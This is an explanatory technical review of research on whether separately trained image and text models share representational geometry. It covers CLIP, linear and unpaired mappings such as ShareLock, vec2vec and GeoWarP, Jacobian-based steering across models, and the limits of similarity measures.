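An intermediate score in the third row is probably the most likely outcome and would be the hardest to interpret. People writing from memory may mention dogs with walks and vets, while photographers show them on sofas. To separate the effect of such differences from an effect of the source itself, researchers could select texts from the separate source so that the same things occur together about as often as in the web captions. If the gap in alignment then closed, that would support the idea that models agree because their data reflect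 the same pattern of events.

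## Translating between image and text models, with and without pairs

If an image model and a text model represent the world alike, a simple map should translate between them, taking a photograph's vector close to its caption's vector. The fewer known image-caption pairs researchers need to find this map, the more the two models' representations must already correspond.

### CLIP and its 400 million pairs

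CLIP used the most pairs, 400 million. Its training minimises a loss, a number that measures how poorly the two networks match the images and captions in a batch. If s_ij is the cosine similarity between image i and caption j, the loss for image i, in the form that Ruthardt and colleagues give, is

loss(i) = −ln [ exp(s_ii / τ) / Σⱼ exp(s_ij / τ) ]

where τ controls how much small differences in similarity count. A second loss does the same for each caption among the images.

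In a batch of four pairs with τ = 0.07, if all four captions are equally similar to the image, the fraction in brackets is 1/4 and the loss is 1.39. If the right caption has a similarity of 0.3 and the other three have 0.1, the fraction rises to 0.85 and the loss falls to 0.16. Training adjusts both networks to lower this loss, so the agreement comes from training on pairs. CLIP's success at matching images with captions is therefore not evidence that models converge on their own, but it does show how accurate a translation can be.

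### One layer between two finished models

Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, connected an existing image model to GPT-J, an existing language model with 6 billion parameters. They left both models unchanged and trained only a single linear layer between them, on about 3 million captioned web images. The layer converts image vectors into vectors that GPT-J takes as input in place of words, and GPT-J then writes a caption.

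The researchers compared image models that had learned from different amounts of language. The caption score in the table is higher when a caption shares informative words with human-written captions.

| Image model | What it learned from | Caption score on COCO | Animal photographs with the right animal named |
|---|---|---|---|
| NF-ResNet50, untrained | Nothing | 4.8 | 0.4% |
| BEIT | Filling in hidden parts of pictures | 22.3 | 13% |
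| NF-ResNet50 | ImageNet class labels | 36.2 | 43% |
| CLIP | Images with captions | 54.9 | 59% |

BEIT was trained without text, yet its captions were far better than those from an untrained network. Most were accurate only in broad terms. When BEIT's captions named the wrong animal, it was about as closely related to the right one as the wrong animals in CLIP's captions were.

Some of the apparent translation comes from patterns GPT-J learned from text, not from the picture. If the vectors indicate a beach, GPT-J may mention a sandcastle because text about beaches often does. On a test of questions about pictures, with four worked examples, GPT-J answered 37.0% correctly with no picture at all and 37.4% with vectors from the untrained network. With BEIT's vectors, it answered only 31.7% correctly.

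More recently, Ruthardt and colleagues connected DINOv2 and Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) with a method called ShareLock, which leaves both models unchanged and trains a small four-layer network to map text vectors into DINOv2's space. Trained on 563,000 pairs, ShareLock correctly classified 51.5% of ImageNet photographs by comparing them with the class names. The original CLIP reached 68.4% with about 700 times as many pairs, and a CLIP model trained from scratch on 2.8 million pairs reached 16.0%.

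ShareLock shows that much of what the task requires is already in DINOv2 and Llama 3, though it doesn't save data overall, because both models had already learned from enormous unpaired collections. With 8.5 million pairs, ShareLock classified 38.7% of ImageNet photographs correctly from Chinese class names, compared with 1.4% for CLIP. Captions in such datasets are mostly English, so its knowledge of Chinese must come largely from Llama 3. ShareLock was worse at fine distinctions. With 563,000 pairs, its accuracy on car models was 5.1%, against CLIP's 64.7%.

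The direction of the map also matters. With 2.8 million pairs, mapping text into the image space gave 54.5% accuracy on ImageNet, but mapping images into the text space gave only 22.4%. Ruthardt and colleagues suggest that language vectors contain information, such as syntax, that nobody could predict from an image.

### Why a fitted map proves less than it seems

Fitting a linear map from image vectors to text vectors can create a match where none existed. If the image vectors have 1,024 entries, the map can generally fit any 1,000 pairs exactly, even when the captions belong to the wrong images. Testing the map on new pairs exposes the false match.

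A map that works on new pairs may still connect two very different representations. Suppose colour accounts for half the variance in an image model's vectors but only 1% in a language model's. A linear map can multiply the language model's colour direction by about seven and discard everything else. It would then predict the colour part of the image vectors well, even though colour barely affects how similar the language model's vectors for two captions are. Such a map shows that both models contain the information, but it is much weaker evidence that the information is equally prominent in both.

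New pairs may also show familiar things, so a map that has learned where to put dogs and where to put buses as separate facts can succeed on new photographs of them. Ruthardt and colleagues' test on held-out classes, described earlier, rules this out. To place a zebra correctly, a map trained only on other animals has to rely on how the language model relates zebras to them. Accuracy with arbitrary codes was close to chance because they contain no such relations.

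When the researchers replaced class names with Wikipedia articles in the same test, accuracy rose by 9.8 percentage points for BERT-Large but by only 1.7 for Gemma 2. Gemma 2 can apparently represent most of the useful information from the name alone. Although the map was not trained on these classes, DINOv2 and Gemma 2 had probably both encountered them (zebras, for example) during their own training.

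### Matching by distances alone

Without any pairs, researchers have to use the distances within each model to match text vectors to images. Suppose an image model places cat and dog at a distance of 1, dog and aeroplane at 4, and cat and aeroplane at 5. A text model has three unlabelled vectors, with distances of 1.1 between P and R, 4.2 between P and Q, and 4.9 between Q and R. P and R are probably the cat and the dog, because they are the only two close together, so Q is the aeroplane. P is closer to Q than R is, so P is the dog.

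Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, turned this reasoning into an optimisation problem. If X holds the distances between images and Y the distances between texts, they look for the assignment π that minimises

Σᵢⱼ ( X_ij − Y_π(i)π(j) )²

In the example, the correct assignment has a total mismatch of 0.06, counting each pair once. Swapping the cat and the dog raises it to 1.46. Ten classes have about 3.6 million possible assignments, which a computer can check one by one, but the number grows so quickly that larger problems need approximate methods.

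For each class, the researchers averaged the vectors of many images and, separately, those of several text prompts. With the best DINOv2 model, they correctly matched 80% of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 and all ten in CINIC-10, a similar collection. Random matching would get 10%. In another test, they sorted CIFAR-10 images into ten clusters without labels, then matched the clusters to the class names. This classified up to 51.1% of the images correctly.

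Results on more classes are less convincing because Schnaus and colleagues used the true pairing to select sets of classes whose distances were especially similar in the two models. Accuracy was high for some sets with fewer than 40 classes but fell as the sets grew. Some of the shared geometry may also be superficial. Even distances between raw pixel values agreed better with captions in the correct order than with shuffled ones, although the agreement was weaker than for trained models. The researchers suggest this is because related pictures often have similar colours, such as green landscapes behind farm animals.

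Translating individual items is harder than matching class averages, and early successes were in translating between text models. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced vec2vec, which learns from vectors that two text models computed for different texts. It trains a translator to produce vectors that a second network can't distinguish from the target model's real ones. The translator is also trained to recover the original vector when translating there and back, and to preserve the similarities between items.

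In 18 of 20 tests, the correct vector was the closest of 8,192 candidates to vec2vec's translation more than 90% of the time. Six of the 20 tests were easy, because the two models' vectors already matched almost perfectly without translation. Many of the others were not easy, and the results on those are impressive. But training was unstable, so the researchers kept the best of several runs. Accuracy on medical records was also often below 20%. The researchers limit their "strong" Platonic hypothesis to models with the same modality and training objective, which excludes pairing DINOv2 with a language model.

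### A rotation found without pairs

Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone*, extended unpaired translation to individual images and captions. Their method, GeoWarP, builds on an approach from Dar's *mini-vec2vec* (2025) and works from broad groups to individual items:

1. Take random samples of 10,000 image vectors and 10,000 text vectors, and divide each sample into 30 clusters.
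2. Match the image clusters to the text clusters so that the CKA between their centres is as high as possible. Do this for 30 different samples and average the results into a rough map.
3. Use the map to guess a caption for each image.
4. Treat the guesses as real pairs and find the rotation that fits them best.
5. Use the rotation to make better guesses, and repeat the last two steps 100 times.

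This procedure isn't given any correct matches, so it can't be fitted to them. A rotation also can't enlarge a weak feature, whereas a general linear map can. The procedure's success is therefore much better evidence of shared geometry than the success of a map fitted to known pairs.

The researchers measured errors with *FOSCTTM*, the fraction of samples closer than the true match. For each image i, let cᵢ be the number of captions that are closer to its translated vector than its own caption is. With n captions,

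FOSCTTM = (1/n) Σᵢ cᵢ / (n − 1)

A perfect translation scores 0 and random guessing scores 0.5. The table shows the results on COCO, averaged over 21 combinations of image and text models except for CLIP. The last column shows what each score would mean for a hypothetical set of 5,000 captions.

| Method | Pairs used | FOSCTTM | Captions closer than the right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0 | 0.5 | 2,500 |
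| mini-vec2vec | 0 | 0.223 | 1,115 |
| GeoWarP | 0 | 0.154 | 770 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 0.0006 | 3 |

The original vec2vec was generally close to random guessing on this task. GeoWarP does much better, but its translations are still very coarse. Suppose a method sorted images and captions perfectly into g equal groups but guessed at random within each group. Its FOSCTTM would be about 1/(2g), so a score of 0.154 corresponds to sorting them into only about three groups.

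However, the method probably places some things quite precisely and others hardly at all. Using the same maps to classify CIFAR-10 images by class name gave an average accuracy of 47.4%, whereas sorting the ten classes into three groups and then guessing within each group would give about 30%.

One of the text models, the sentence encoder all-mpnet-base-v2, was trained on COCO captions, which could have helped it. But the method also worked with DINOv2 and Qwen3-8B, an ordinary language model. For these two models, the researchers compared GeoWarP with seven methods that use known pairs. Six needed between 100 and 500 pairs to match GeoWarP's results with none, and the seventh never matched them. The geometry the two models share was therefore about as useful as a few hundred known pairs. With 20 pairs, GeoWarP did as well as or better than five of the seven methods did with 1,000.

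Although the method was not given the pairs of COCO images and captions, it might still have benefited from every image having a matching caption in the data. The researchers therefore fitted the rotation to COCO images and to captions from a separate dataset, Stanford Paragraph Captions. The average FOSCTTM rose to 0.236, but most combinations of models worked about as well as before. Some matching pairs may have remained, because the Stanford captions describe photographs from Visual Genome, which drew on COCO.

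Switching to Stanford's captions helps to rule out hidden pairing in the data used to fit the rotation. It doesn't change the data the models were trained on, however, so the test also can't rule out agreement caused by a shared source of training data.

Unpaired translation works best between models that are already similar. Across pairs of modalities from seven fields, including medicine, chemistry and astronomy, similarity as measured by CKA explained 69% of the variation in GeoWarP's success. But calculating CKA requires known pairs, so researchers with only unpaired data can't yet tell in advance whether a translation will work well.

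### Moving a word into an image model

To test whether shared geometry affects what the models do, Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared the directions that change a model's output.

At a chosen layer, they measured how small changes to the internal vector alter the vector at the final layer, and averaged this over many inputs. The result is a table of derivatives, J, called a Jacobian. If u_t is the vector that the model uses to score word t at the output, then

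v_t = Jᵀ u_t

is the direction at the earlier layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. Adding v_elephant to the internal vectors, for example, makes "elephant" more likely.

Murphy and Brostow computed these vectors for Llama 3.1, which was trained only on text, and for Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about images. They used 1,446 words to fit a rotation between the two sets of vectors, then tested it on other words. In one test, they subtracted Llama's vector for "dog" from its vector for "elephant", rotated the difference, and added it to Qwen3-VL's internal vectors for a photograph of a dog. Qwen3-VL then answered that the picture showed an elephant.

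To check whether changing the vectors had the same effect as changing the picture, they placed two dog photographs side by side and altered the vectors for only one half. In 92% of tests, Qwen3-VL named the new object in that half alone. The rate was 90% when that half held a real photograph of the new object, and 0% when the alteration used a rotation fitted to shuffled words.

Some of the effect comes from pushing the model towards an answer regardless of what the picture shows. When the researchers added the same difference vectors to blank grey images, Qwen3-VL still named the new object 26% of the time. Simple word statistics can also change many answers. GloVe vectors, an older kind of word vector based on which words occur together, changed the answer in 51% of tests on whole photographs, compared with 87% for the rotated vectors. But the rotated vectors also changed most answers about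 the object's attributes, which a push towards one word would not easily explain.

Qwen3-VL learned from paired images and text, so this experiment can't show that separately trained models represent the world alike. The researchers therefore repeated it with 19 image classifiers trained on ImageNet labels and never on text. They fitted the rotation on just under 600 class names and tested it on 120 others. For every combination of models, a rotated vector from a language model raised the classifier's score for the intended class. Vectors from the classifiers also worked in language models.

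A language model's vector had only 23% of the effect of the classifier's own vector, and a classifier's vector had only 20% of the effect of the language model's own. About two thirds of the increase in scores was shared with closely related classes, so a vector for one breed of dog would mostly raise the scores of dogs in general.

Language also partly shaped the classifiers, because they were trained to sort images into 1,000 classes that people had chosen and named. DINOv2, which learned without labels, gives a stricter test. Murphy and Brostow added a simple classification layer to give it classes to predict. Its output directions agreed less with those of the language models (0.140 on mutual kNN) than did those of a network with randomised layers (0.174). The added layer may be a poor substitute for a real output, but so far there is no evidence of this kind of agreement for the type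 of image model at the centre of the Platonic hypothesis.

### Similar representations, different reasoning

Usama and Chang concluded that language models that represent a problem similarly often solve it differently. For each model, they found the first layer from which a simple classifier could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The average similarity between models' representations, measured by CKA, was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. They interpret this as evidence that the models encode problems similarly but produce answers differently.

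It is unclear what this large drop means. The same paper reports a CKA of 0.917 in deep layers, so 0.274 can't describe late layers in general. Murphy and Brostow found the opposite trend when they compared the output directions of single words across 23 language models, with CKA rising from 0.50 in the first layer to 0.78 in late layers. But they used the average effect of individual words, while the first paper used vectors for whole reasoning problems. Models could be similar in what makes them output "elephant" and still process a science question differently.

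Usama and Chang also tested whether models use the information they share. They trained a classifier to predict from one model's internal vectors whether its answers were correct, and the classifier was 66% accurate on another model. When they removed the directions that such classifiers relied on, only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers changed. They conclude that models share information about correctness but barely use it.

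The experiment doesn't support a conclusion that strong. Always guessing the more common outcome would be 62.9% accurate, so the classifier found very little shared information, and removing it should have little effect. The answers may also depend on combinations of features that no single set of directions captures.

The study does show, more narrowly, that a high similarity score doesn't measure shared reasoning. Pairs of models had a higher similarity score (CKA) on problems where they gave different answers (0.951) than on problems where they agreed (0.906). The study tested only models that process text, so it doesn't show whether the same pattern holds between image and text models.

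### When forcing models to agree helps

If agreement between image and text models were always a sign of better representations, training them to agree should improve both. Fang, Zhang and Chan (2025), in *To Align or Not to Align*, tested this by adding a CLIP-style loss to the training of two networks that each had a task of their own:

total loss = task loss + λ · alignment loss

With λ = 0, the networks train independently. As λ increases, training puts more weight on giving paired inputs similar vectors.

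They used Tjandrasuwita and colleagues' synthetic data and varied how many of the features that determine the label were available to both networks.

| Shared features, out of 8 | Effect of stronger alignment on accuracy |
|---|---|
| 6 or 8 | Rises, then levels off |
| 4 | Rises until λ is about 0.4 to 0.6, then falls |
| 0 or 2 | Falls steadily |

The similarity scores rose with λ in every case, including those where accuracy fell. A higher score therefore doesn't mean that either network has become better at its task.

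The alignment loss rewards only information that both inputs share. If an image shows a car's pose but the caption omits it, representing the pose makes the image vector harder to match with the caption's, so training tends to remove it. Losing the pose doesn't hurt car recognition, but it makes it harder to judge which way the cars are facing. The networks in these experiments had only 12 units per layer, which probably made the conflict worse, since a larger network could represent shared and unshared features separately.

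Results on real data were similar but less pronounced. In a dataset of videos labelled for sentiment, the speakers' faces provided almost no information that the transcript lacked, and the vision network generally improved as alignment with the text became stronger. The text network had more information of its own, and its accuracy peaked at λ = 0.75 before falling slightly. For images of handwritten digits paired with spoken ones, alignment slightly helped the audio network and slightly hurt the vision network, which had far more information to lose.

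### Carrying interpretability tools between models

Interpretability researchers look for directions inside a model that correspond to particular concepts. They can use these directions to detect a concept or change the model's behaviour. Finding them is slow, so it would be useful to find a direction once and translate it into other models.

Rotations look promising for translating between language models. Murphy and Brostow fitted rotations on 6,000 words and compared the side effects of a translated vector and the receiving model's own vector on thousands of other words. The correlation was 0.78 in middle layers, compared with 0.85 for the best linear map. Training to predict the next word doesn't guarantee that a rotation will work, since Balestriero and LeCun showed that it allows a model's vectors to differ by any invertible linear transformation, not just a rotation.

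Between language models and image classifiers, the rotation also had about 84% of the effect of the best linear map, but that map had only about a quarter of the effect of the receiving model's own vector. Anyone judging a translated tool therefore needs to compare it with one built directly in the receiving model, at least for a few concepts. They also need to test it on concepts that weren't used to fit the map, for the same reasons as with captions.

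A translated direction is likely to be less specific than the original. If most of its effect extends to related classes, a wolf detector found in a language model might also respond to huskies when translated to an image model. Without paired images and text, the maps are even coarser, and a researcher could not check which concepts were mapped correctly.

Researchers also try to identify which attention heads, the components that move information between words, a model needs for a task, and this method doesn't depend on directions. Usama and Chang found that switching off the most important single heads changed 43% to 63% of answers in four models, but only 20% in two models with a different attention design. A rotation can't translate a finding about one head into a model that spreads the same work over many heads.
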